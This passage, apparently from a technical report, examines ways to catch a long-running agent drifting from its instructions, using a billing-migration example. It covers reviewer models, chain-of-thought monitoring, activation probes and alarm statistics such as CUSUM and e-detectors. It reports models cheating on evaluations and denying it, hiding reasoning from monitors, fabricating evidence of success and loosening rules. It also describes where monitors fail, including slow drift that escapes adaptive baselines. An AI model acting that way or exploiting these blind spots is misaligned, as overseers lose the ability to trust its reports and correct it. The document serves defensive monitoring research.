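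In live use, DeAction took 7.2 seconds of an average 28.1-second step. That adds up to two hours over 1,000 steps, even though the quick check alone approved 45% of the actions. Much of the overhead depends on how the reviewer reads the history. Ning and colleagues had a model condense each step into about 41 tokens, and the reviewer did better with these summaries than with screenshots or a bare list of actions. By the end of the migration, the summaries would total 41,000 tokens, and over the whole run the reviewer would read about 20 million tokens of history instead of 750 million. But short summaries can lose the same details as compaction. For example, "Tested a repair script on a scratch copy" is accurate but omits that the script changes invoices.

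A reviewer and a one-class monitor tend to miss different failures. Dubey had Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, judge a sample of the recorded runs. It caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy runs. It recognised all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases in which corrupted material had entered the agent's context. The one-class monitor caught every failure of that second type in the same set of runs.

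Judging actions one at a time has a more basic limit. Even a perfect reviewer of single actions would approve step 400, which satisfies all three of Ning and colleagues' conditions because the agent is trying to complete the migration and has changed nothing outside a scratch copy. To object, the reviewer would have to consider what the script is for, and the clearest statement of that is in the agent's reasoning.

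### What written reasoning adds

The chain of thought can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it, as it did at step 400 of the migration. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that monitors with access to written reasoning outperform action-only monitors in practical settings, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The extra work is modest if a reviewer is already reading the run, since it only has to process more text.

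However, the relevant reasoning may be missing. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that all five models it tested cheated in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that the monitor flagged, because models can vary how much they write before an action. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably fill this gap, since they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

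Reasoning can also make a bad action look acceptable. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which a reviewer model missed considerably more violations when it read the agent's full reasoning as well as its actions. The result is unexplained and comes from one pair of closely related models. But the migration illustrates the risk, because the sentence that reveals the drift is also an argument for it, and a reviewer might find that argument as convincing as the agent did. One precaution, apparently untested, would be to have the reviewer compare the action with the original rule before it reads the agent's justification.

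Written reasoning is also becoming less informative as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's measurements of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misconduct. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes in architecture improve it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI concludes from them that monitoring through written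 reasoning will become harder as models grow more capable.

The signal still has some use for now. AISI still considers monitoring valuable where misconduct is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, according to a Chinese news summary of its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). But reinterpreting a rule requires very little reasoning. A model that can solve a hard problem without written working can easily decide, without writing it down, that a blank field doesn't count as part of an invoice. A company should therefore take a worrying sentence in the reasoning seriously, but not be much reassured if there isn't one. It should also test again with each new model how often the reasoning states what the agent is about to do.

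### Which signals would move in the migration

Nobody has run these monitors on the migration, so the table gives the behaviour their designs and results suggest. It assumes the reviewers have their own copy of the original instruction, which improved detection in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

| Signal | Cost per step | At step 400 | First likely alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing live invoices with the originals | One database query | No change | Step 560, after the script has run |
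| One-class monitor | Under a millisecond | Little change, since healthy runs also test scripts | Step 560 or 640, if healthy runs never write to the live billing table |
| Scorer trained on outcomes | A small network, no model call | Little change | Possibly never, if similar runs passed their tests |
| Distance from the goal | Far less than a reviewer call | Little change, since the work is still about the migration | Possibly never |
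| Reviewer reading the latest action | Several seconds | No alarm, since only a copy changes | Step 560, before the script runs |
| Reviewer reading the whole prefix | About ten seconds | Possible, if it asks what the script is for | Step 400 or 560 |
| Reviewer reading the prefix and the reasoning | Slightly more | Likely, if the agent writes down its new interpretation and the reviewer rejects it | Step 400 |

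The first and fifth rows differ by only a moment, but that moment determines whether the live invoices change at all. The company could get most of that benefit more cheaply with a rule that blocks any command that writes to the live billing table. Neither can provide the earlier warning. At 20 seconds a step, an alarm at step 400 would give an engineer 53 minutes to correct the agent's interpretation before it affects a live invoice, and the agent would not yet have built another 160 steps of work on that interpretation.

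A reviewer sensitive enough to object at step 400 would probably also object to harmless steps that involve billing data, such as counting the rows at step 230. The agent's reasoning distinguishes the two steps, because at step 230 it proposes only to count and at step 400 it changes the meaning of the rule. If the agent made that change without writing it down, the steps would differ only in a script run on a scratch copy, and its actions would provide no unmistakable evidence until step 560.

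## Signals read from the model's internal activations

Even if the migration agent doesn't write down its new interpretation of the rule at step 400, the model's activations may reflect it, because the model computes them while choosing the repair script. The company can read the activations only if it runs the model itself.

### Activations and linear probes

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces an updated list of numbers for the token, called its activations. In Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, each list has 4,096 numbers. The layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the list for the last token of a command can reflect the user's instruction and the steps taken since.

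A single number in the list rarely means anything recognisable. But many properties of a text correspond to a direction, in the sense that texts with the property tend to lie further along it than texts without it. A linear probe measures how far along such a direction a token lies. If h is the token's list of d numbers, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, the probe's score is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d·h_d + b.

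The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score s to a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose h has three numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (0.5, −1, 2), w = (1, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −0.6. Then s = 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, and σ(s) is about 0.73.

Developers train a probe by running the model on labelled examples, recording the activations, and adjusting w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The model stays the same. The probe can pick up any difference between the groups, so if all the bad examples come from long runs, it may learn to detect only run length.

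### Combining the scores of many tokens

A step of 1,500 tokens gives 1,500 scores, and the monitor has to combine them. The simplest method is to average them, but this can hide a short signal. Suppose the agent's reinterpretation of the rule takes up 15 consecutive tokens that each score 5, while the other 1,485 score −1. The average is −0.94, barely above the −1 of a harmless step. Taking the highest score instead gives 5, but a single stray token in a harmless step could also produce a 5. A compromise is to average within short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, the reinterpretation still scores 5, while one stray token scores only −0.4.

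An attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts towards the average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared these designs in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash on requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on very long prompts that surrounded a request with software code. They also tested the probes on conversations that begin harmlessly and turn into an attack over several turns.

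| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Gradual attacks missed | False alarms, harmless security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
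| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reviewer model | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Short windows solved most of the problem with long prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The gradual attacks are closer to drift, and the windowed probe missed about twice as many of them as the reviewer model did, though it raised fewer false alarms. A harmful intention that emerges over several turns may not be concentrated in any one stretch of ten tokens.

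These probes read only what users send to the model. Kramár and colleagues did not study whether a probe could flag an agent partway through a run. There, the monitor should probably use the highest-scoring window in the latest step rather than in the whole prefix. Otherwise, as with the Intent Drift Score, a single stray window could keep the alarm on for the rest of the run.

### What a probe costs

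A linear probe takes almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. A forward pass, which takes one token through all the layers, needs roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every parameter it uses. Qwen3.5-397B uses about 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, so a forward pass takes about 34 billion operations. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) place a linear probe on each of six layers of this model. The six probes have 24,582 parameters in total and need about 49,000 operations per token, so the forward pass takes about 690,000 times as much arithmetic. Over the 1.5 million tokens of the migration, the probes would need about as much arithmetic as the model needs for two tokens.

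Storing the activations from six layers at two bytes per number would take about 74 gigabytes over the run, so the software should score each token and then discard its activations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also test two larger probes that read all six layers and many tokens together. Their EFC probe condenses each token's activations into 64 numbers, then uses the averages of those numbers and their covariance, which measures how they rise and fall together. The averages can show that a passage mentions billing records and makes an exception to something, and the covariance can show whether these two features occur in the same tokens. The axial probe is a small neural network that compares tokens within each layer and then layers within each token. The EFC probe has 3.2 million parameters and the axial probe 7.3 million, each less than a thousandth of the number of parameters the model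 uses for each token.

To apply the probes to agents, these researchers' software adds a question to a copy of the run after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and supplies an answer. The probe scores this exchange once with "No" and once with "Yes". The monitor uses the difference between the two scores, which removes the effect of anything in the context that raises both equally. Processing the added text takes more compute than the probes themselves. If each version takes 30 tokens, the model processes 60 extra tokens per step, 4% more than the 1,500 it already handles.

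That estimate assumes the model can reuse its earlier computation on the rest of the run. In the main tests on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3, the copy left out the agent's previous reasoning, and removing that reasoning changes the activations of everything after it. The model would therefore have to process the commands and outputs a second time. If those made up two thirds of the migration, the monitor would increase the number of tokens the model processes as input by about 70%. Much of the remaining saving over a reviewer model would come from not writing out a judgement.

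### Probes for statements the model believes false

The probes in *Telling FIBS* are trained to detect statements that the model makes while believing them to be false. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 groups, and half of the transcripts contain such a statement. Most extend an existing conversation with a question, such as whether the previous answer was accurate, and an honest or dishonest reply. The transcript or a well-known fact establishes the truth, so the same labels can be used for any competent model. Hollinsworth and colleagues balanced the set for length and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

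They tested the probes on recorded runs from two collections of simulated agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. In some runs, the agent also worked on something the user had not asked for. A reviewer model marked the first step of this unrequested work as the onset. Every step from the onset onwards counted as bad, and all other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as good. The probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors that read only actions.

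The difference was larger at a strict threshold that flagged 1% of good steps. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the EFC probe flagged 73% of the bad steps on SHADE-Arena. Across the two collections, it flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more bad steps than a reviewer running on Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. No probe design was best for every agent. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear probes flagged 46% of bad steps on SHADE-Arena, while the EFC probe flagged 29%. Results were much worse on small models. The EFC probe flagged only 14% of bad steps for Qwen3.5-2B.

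Part of the probes' advantage may come from the text monitors not receiving the agent's reasoning or system prompt. Filters at commercial providers also blocked some requests, which hurt the monitors running on those companies' models. Even so, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged slightly more bad steps than any probe when Kimi K3 was the agent on SHADE-Arena. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same steps they used for testing, and Gao's audit found that thresholds can perform much worse on new tasks.

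The published scores don't measure how soon after the onset an alarm would come. A probe could flag 73% of the bad steps in a run and still miss the first several. In the one run the paper plots step by step, the axial probe's score crosses the threshold at the onset. False alarms were more of a problem in long runs, and on BashArena the researchers had to use a more specific question to limit them.

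The main difficulty for the migration is that the agent can drift without saying anything it believes is false. At step 560, the agent believes that filling in missing customer numbers leaves the invoices intact. If the software asks whether it has broken the rule about billing records, the agent can sincerely deny it, so a probe for lies may detect nothing. A factual question would work better, such as whether the agent has changed any rows in the billing table, because the database has just reported 340 changed rows. But the company can get that answer more reliably by querying the database.

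One experiment shows how closely these probes depend on what a model believes in its current context. The researchers trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users of the free service. A probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. An agent working from a summary that loosened its instructions could likewise believe that it has followed them, and a probe could then miss its false claim.

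Such a probe would be better suited to catching the fabricated evidence of success that Zhao and colleagues found in failed runs, though most of it appeared too late for detection to save the task.

### The Assistant Axis

Some internal signals don't depend on a false statement. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how closely a model keeps to its usual character as an assistant. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, including editors, pirates and ghosts, and averaged the activations for each role. The axis is

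v = (average activations as the ordinary assistant) − (average activations across the roles).

The score for a turn is the dot product of the activation h and the direction v, averaged over the tokens of the reply. It falls as the model moves away from its usual character. Calculating it takes as much arithmetic as one linear probe and requires no examples of failed runs.

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 of each kind. The models moved well away from the assistant end in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In coding and writing tasks, they moved only slightly and stayed within the normal range. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous turn. A model's position on the axis therefore seems to reflect what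 the user has just said more than a gradual slide.

In a separate test, position on the axis also correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). The correlation is only moderate because distance from the assistant doesn't show what kind of character the model has moved towards. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers. There is some evidence that position on the axis also helps cause the behaviour. When the researchers stopped the models' activations from falling below a typical level along the axis, harmful responses to role-playing attacks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on the researchers' capability tests.

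The signal would probably change little during the migration, which is a coding task with no emotional content. It might change more over 1,000 steps than over 15 turns, since Ding and colleagues found that a very long coding session changed the manner of many models. But the migration agent could repair invoices while still sounding like a careful assistant, so the signal might not reveal the repairs.

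### Whether activations add information

Gao's audit compared activation monitors with text monitors because an ideal reader of the text would gain nothing from the activations. To state this exactly, let X be all the text the model has read and written so far, and let H be its activations. For a model with fixed weights, H is a function of X. If Y is whether the agent will later alter a billing record, then

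I(Y; H | X) = 0,

where the left-hand side is the amount that learning H reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X.

Unlike an ideal reader, a real monitor has limited time. The model has already done a great deal of work on the text, and a probe can use the result with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to repeat it. Similarly, a list of a large number's prime factors adds no information, because the number determines them, but it saves anyone who needs the factors from calculating them. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes matched or outperformed language models as classifiers at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

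The argument also assumes that the text monitor has the same text as the model. A customer who receives the reasoning only as an encrypted block does not, and activations computed from that reasoning could reveal something the customer's monitor can't read. Access to the weights matters too. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, one lying and the other honest. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but the axial probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. Someone with only the text could not have done so without also having the weights, and even then the obvious way would be to run the model and examine its activations.

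A monitor may need the particular activations that produced the agent's behaviour, or it may be able to recompute something similar from a record of the run. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open-weight models. The models answered two-choice moral questions after the user had hinted at one of the answers. A monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small set of extra weights that became active only after the answer, so it could use the activations from the whole conversation without changing them.

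The researchers trained more monitors on altered copies of each conversation. They paraphrased the text in one copy, put the original text into a single message in another, and added a note to a third saying that the conversation was a replay. Each alteration changed the activations, but the monitors still had to predict what the model had done in the original conversation.

Monitors that used the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, depending on the model. The best monitors trained on altered copies reached 0.95 to 0.97, at most 0.014 lower. The gap was often larger in cases where paraphrasing the question changed whether the hint affected the model. A much simpler signal, the difference between the probabilities the model gave to its two possible answers, reached 0.92 to 0.96. It was far less reliable in those paraphrase-sensitive cases, and an agent choosing among thousands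 of possible commands has no equivalent pair of answers.

This experiment suggests that the exact original activations matter little, at least for simple behaviour. It doesn't show that activations themselves matter little, because the monitors trained on altered copies still used the same model's activations. Oldfield and colleagues cite other studies in which monitors with access to activations did not consistently outperform monitors that read only text. None of their own tests involved written reasoning or long tasks. If the result holds for agents, a company with an open-weight model could keep only the text of each run and recompute the activations when it wants to try a new probe on old migrations.

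### Probes after a model update

A probe's weights fit one version of one model, so updating the model can make the probe less accurate. Duan found that the loss depended heavily on what the probe detected. Across all the updates tested, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was usually still present in the activations but encoded along a different direction.

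*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on a small Qwen model lost a similar amount, 8 to 10 points of AUROC, after further training. It also tests probes that describe each activation by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples. This relation should change less than the activation itself. On a somewhat larger Qwen model, these probes lost an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points.

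An update can make an alarm threshold unreliable even if AUROC hardly changes. Suppose the scores of harmless steps follow a bell curve and the operator sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, so that 1% of harmless steps trigger an alarm. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, 15% of them will. AUROC stays the same because the scores of bad steps rise by the same amount.

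Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of public models. In the worst of 18 tests, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, a migration of 1,000 harmless steps would produce about 150 false alarms instead of ten. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any test. The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests and two of the other nine, but the two groups used different kinds of updates and input formats, so these counts don't give a typical failure rate. In one test the rate fell by at least half, which would make a monitor more permissive without anyone noticing.

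Realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired the AUROC in all of Duan's cases that needed it, but it did not reliably correct the false alarm rate. With one version of the method, the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases that Shire and Kim examined. Resetting the threshold worked better. They ran a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and chose the threshold that 1% of them exceeded, which brought the rate back to its target in all nine of the first group of tests. The company could do the same with harmless steps from its rehearsals without any new labels, but it would still need labelled examples of drift to check that the probe detects as much as before.

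### How far to rely on internal monitors

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, as of December, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern about written reasoning that OpenAI and AISI have also raised. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

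That caution seems at least as appropriate for a probe meant to catch the migration agent at step 400. The probes described here were trained to detect requests for cyberattacks, false statements and departures from an assistant's manner. None were trained on agents that loosened a rule they still meant to obey. A company with an open-weight agent could create such examples from its rehearsals by labelling the steps where the agent keeps to the billing rule and those where it makes an exception. It should include harmless steps that also handle invoices, or the probe may learn to detect billing data instead of drift. It should then train a text classifier on the same steps and keep the probe only if it catches more drift than the classifier at the same false alarm rate, or as much at a lower cost.

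## Turning a stream of scores into an alarm

If a probe or reviewer model scores each of the migration's 1,000 steps, the company needs a rule for when the scores justify stopping the agent. Over a long run, a fixed threshold on single scores gives many false alarms unless it is so high that it misses most drift. Rules that add up evidence over several steps can do better if drift affects more than one score.

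### False alarms over a whole run

Suppose each harmless step has a probability p of scoring above the threshold, independently of the other steps. The probability of at least one false alarm in n harmless steps is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, 63% of harmless 1,000-step runs will raise an alarm. If p is 1%, the strict setting in the tests of probes for false statements, almost every run will. Keeping false alarms to 5% of runs requires a p of about 0.005%, or one harmless step in 20,000. In real runs high scores tend to cluster, so a p of 0.1% would probably raise alarms in fewer than 63% of them. Even with clustering, a p of 0.005% keeps false alarms to 5% of runs, because the probability of a false alarm in a run cannot exceed n × p.

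A rate this low is hard to measure one step at a time, so it is easier to calibrate on whole runs. A harmless run raises a false alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold. The company can therefore record the highest score in each of n harmless rehearsals and use the largest of these as its threshold. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, prove a general version of this method. The threshold fails to keep false alarms below a limit α only if all n rehearsals happen to come from the lowest-scoring 1 − α of harmless runs, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. To keep that risk to δ, the company needs

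n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For a 5% limit with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, and the company needs at least 59 independent good runs. A 1% limit requires 299. With fifty rehearsals, the lowest limit the company can certify is 5.8%.

With exactly 59 runs, the highest score sets the threshold, so one unusual rehearsal may put it above most drift. With 93, the company can use the second-highest score instead. The rehearsals must also be harmless, because unnoticed drift in one would raise the threshold. Finally, 59 restarts on one database are weak evidence about a different database.

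A weaker guarantee needs fewer runs. Schirmer and colleagues compare a high-probability guarantee like the one above with conformal risk control, which limits the false alarm rate only on average over the calibration sets the company might have drawn. If R̂ is the share of n calibration runs that raise a false alarm, the method picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) · R̂ + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

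where ε is the limit. For a limit of 5%, 19 runs are enough if none of them raises an alarm. But there is a 38% chance that a threshold from 19 runs has a true false alarm rate above 5%. A company that calibrates once and then relies on the result for months should prefer the stronger guarantee.

### Adding up weak evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a standard method for detecting a lasting change in a stream of readings. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, it starts from two probability distributions, f₀ for the scores of harmless steps and f₁ for the scores of drifting ones. For each new score x, the monitor calculates the log-likelihood ratio

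ℓ(x) = ln( f₁(x) / f₀(x) ),

which is positive if the score is more typical of drift and negative if it is more typical of harmless work. The monitor adds this number to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ)), with W₀ = 0.

The detector raises an alarm when its running total reaches a threshold h. The total cannot fall below zero. Otherwise, 400 harmless steps would build up a large negative total, which the drift would have to cancel before the detector could raise an alarm.

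Suppose the scores of harmless steps follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and drift raises the mean to 1. Then ℓ(x) = x − 0.5. Three harmless steps that score 0.3, −0.8 and 1.1 take the total to 0, 0 and 0.6. Three drifting steps that score 1.4, 0.2 and 2.0 then take it to 1.5, 1.2 and 2.7.

Setting the threshold h to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ harmless steps before a false alarm. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this result to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough. For γ = 10,000, h is about 9.2, and at most one in ten harmless 1,000-step runs will raise a false alarm.

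After drift begins, each step raises the total by an average of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of f₁ from f₀. It measures how much information one score carries about drift, in units called nats. The total has to climb to ln γ, so the average delay is roughly

delay ≈ ln γ / D.

If two bell curves have equal spread and their means are k standard deviations apart, D is k²/2. The table compares CUSUM with a threshold on single scores that gives one false alarm per 10,000 harmless steps.

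| Shift in the mean score | D, in nats | AUROC of a single score | Average delay, CUSUM | Average delay, single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.64 | 74 steps | about 1,550 steps |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 18 steps | about 300 steps |
| 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 5 steps | 23 steps |

The formula is also close to the lower limit on the delay for any method. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, Lorden proved in 1971 that for large γ the smallest achievable worst-case delay is about ln γ / D.

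Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms adds little delay. Doubling γ to 20,000 limits false alarms to 5% of 1,000-step runs and adds between one and two steps of delay for a shift of 1. Lowering the threshold shortens the delay but can do more harm by causing false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected the change 60 readings later, while a threshold of 1 would have given a false alarm at reading 112.

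CUSUM is less suitable for drift that shows in only one step. With scores tuned to a shift of 2, a drifting step adds 2 to the total on average and a harmless one subtracts 2, so the evidence from one suspicious step is usually gone a step later. Xie and colleagues note that a threshold on single scores gives the best chance of an alarm at the moment of the change. The company could run both rules and allow each false alarms in 2.5% of runs.

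### How strong the signal has to be

Substituting ln γ / D for the detection delay in the timing condition, detection delay + response time < recovery window, gives

D ≥ ln γ / (recovery window − response time).

This requirement is a first-order estimate from combining the two formulas, not a published result. For bell curves of equal spread, it converts to an AUROC of Φ(√D), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table applies it with γ = 10,000. The first three rows use windows from the migration, which run from the onset at step 400 to either the loss of the backup at step 700 or the first change in live invoices at step 560. They assume a response time of 30 or 50 minutes.

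| Recovery window | Response time | Steps left for detection | D needed, in nats | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 90 steps | 210 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 160 steps | 90 steps | 70 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 160 steps | 150 steps | 10 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 5 steps | 1 step | 4 | 2.3 | 0.94 |
| 2 steps | 1 step | 1 | 9.2 | 0.999 |

With plenty of time, even a score that barely beats chance would be enough. If the window is five steps and the response takes one, the score needs an AUROC of about 0.94. If the window is only one step, as in the median failed command-line run, and the response takes one step, no score is strong enough.

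These figures are optimistic because only the average delay fits the window, so a substantial share of alarms would still come too late. They are also rough when the delay is short, because one unusual score can greatly change a total over four steps.

The most important assumption is that every step after the onset contains evidence of drift. In the migration, the clearest evidence may be in the reasoning at step 400, and the agent may then do 159 steps of ordinary work before it touches the live invoices. If only step 400 shows the drift, the 0.64 in the second row does not apply. The score for that one step would have to exceed a threshold that only one harmless step in 10,000 exceeds. To catch the drift even half the time, the monitor would need an AUROC of about 0.996. Shortening the response therefore helps much less when the signal is brief than when it persists.

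Real scores also lose information. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied CUSUM to text from language models to raise an alarm soon after a model starts to state things its source does not support. The input was 33 measurements per token. The test allowed one false alarm per 100 harmless tokens, which is a loose limit for answers of about 120 tokens. At that limit, the formula gave a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens, while a small recurrent network with CUSUM averaged 11.5 tokens on the only 24% of onsets it caught.

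Most of the gap came from the network's single score, which carried only 0.78 nats per token, while the 33 measurements together carried about 3.5. That loss alone raises the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. Rescaling the score could not change this, and adding further measurements didn't help. Better scoring also reduced the delay more than accumulation did. Replacing a linear classifier with a nonlinear one cut the delay from 30.8 tokens to 17.9, and adding up the scores saved another 4.5. A CUSUM that assumed the wrong distributions took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier without accumulation. The company should therefore estimate D from the scores its monitor produces in rehearsals, and improve the signal before it refines the alarm rule.

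### Slow drift and moving baselines

Drift may also build up gradually. Suppose the mean score rises by 0.01 standard deviations at every step after drift begins. The shift at step t is then 0.01t, and that step contributes (0.01t)²/2 nats. The total after t steps is about 0.00005 × t³/3, which reaches 9.2 nats after about 82 steps, when the mean has risen by 0.82 standard deviations.

That delay assumes an ideal detector, designed for this exact ramp. A CUSUM tuned to a sudden shift of 1 takes about 93 steps, because its total tends to fall until the shift passes 0.5. If the ramp began at step 400 of the migration, the ideal detector would raise an alarm at about step 482. After a 90-step response, the agent would stop at about step 572, too late to prevent the first changes to live invoices but well before the backup is lost.

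A moving baseline can prevent the alarm altogether. Suppose the monitor compares each score with the average of the previous 50, as many dashboards do. If the scores rise by 0.01 standard deviations per step, that average lags by about 25 steps, so the difference stays near 0.26. It is still 0.26 after 500 steps, when the score is five standard deviations above its starting level. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of one standard deviation subtracts 0.5 from each difference before adding it to the total, so the total tends to fall throughout.

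If the CUSUM total still tends to fall after the onset of drift, an alarm requires an unlikely series of high scores. *Many Steps into One* (2026) finds that the delay then grows as a power of the average time between false alarms, not as its logarithm. If the power is one half, making false alarms 100 times rarer makes the delay ten times as long. To avoid this, the company should tune CUSUM to the smallest shift it needs to detect.

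Moving baselines are useful because the behaviour of a healthy system can change too. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates that a monitor for groups of agents that learn as they work needs an adaptive baseline, but that an adversary who changes slowly enough can escape any such monitor. The migration agent isn't an adversary, but a moving baseline would absorb gradual drift in its behaviour in the same way.

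A baseline from the start of the run avoids this problem but assumes that the start was healthy. In one experiment in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), even the conversations meant to stay stable deteriorated, so for one measure, most versions of the monitor had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. A monitor that first collected its own baseline also could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although the planned drift began at turn 34. For the migration, a better baseline is the same stage of healthy rehearsals, so that step 400 of the current run is compared with steps near 400 in the rehearsals. This baseline can account for the normal effects of compaction without absorbing the current run's drift.

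### Betting that something is wrong

CUSUM's guarantee depends on knowing the distribution of harmless scores. An e-process can give a guarantee over a whole run under weaker assumptions. It tracks the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and repeatedly bets that the run is not harmless. If the run is harmless, each bet multiplies the money by at most 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the money ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, however many steps the run takes. To limit false alarms to 5% of harmless runs, the monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20.

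Suppose a reviewer model flags 10% of harmless steps and 30% of drifting ones. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1 = 3 after a flag and by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 after a step with no flag. In a harmless run, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) = 1. Three flags in a row at the start would take the money to 27 and raise an alarm. The guarantee holds as long as the next harmless step never has more than a 10% chance of a flag, whatever came before, so the steps don't have to be independent.

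This bet loses money while nothing is wrong. After 400 harmless steps, the gambler would typically have about 10⁻²⁰ units left. Reaching 20 units would then take about 320 drifting steps, so the alarm would sound near step 720, after the agent has deleted the backup.

An e-detector solves this problem by starting a new bet at every step, in case the drift begins there. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a version that adds up the money from all the bets:

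Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁) · eₜ, with M₀ = 0,

where eₜ is the multiplier at step t. An alarm at 1/α now guarantees an average of at least 1/α harmless steps before a false alarm, a theorem from *E-detectors* (2022). With a threshold of 10,000 and the same reviewer, the delay falls to roughly 60 steps, so the alarm would come near step 460.

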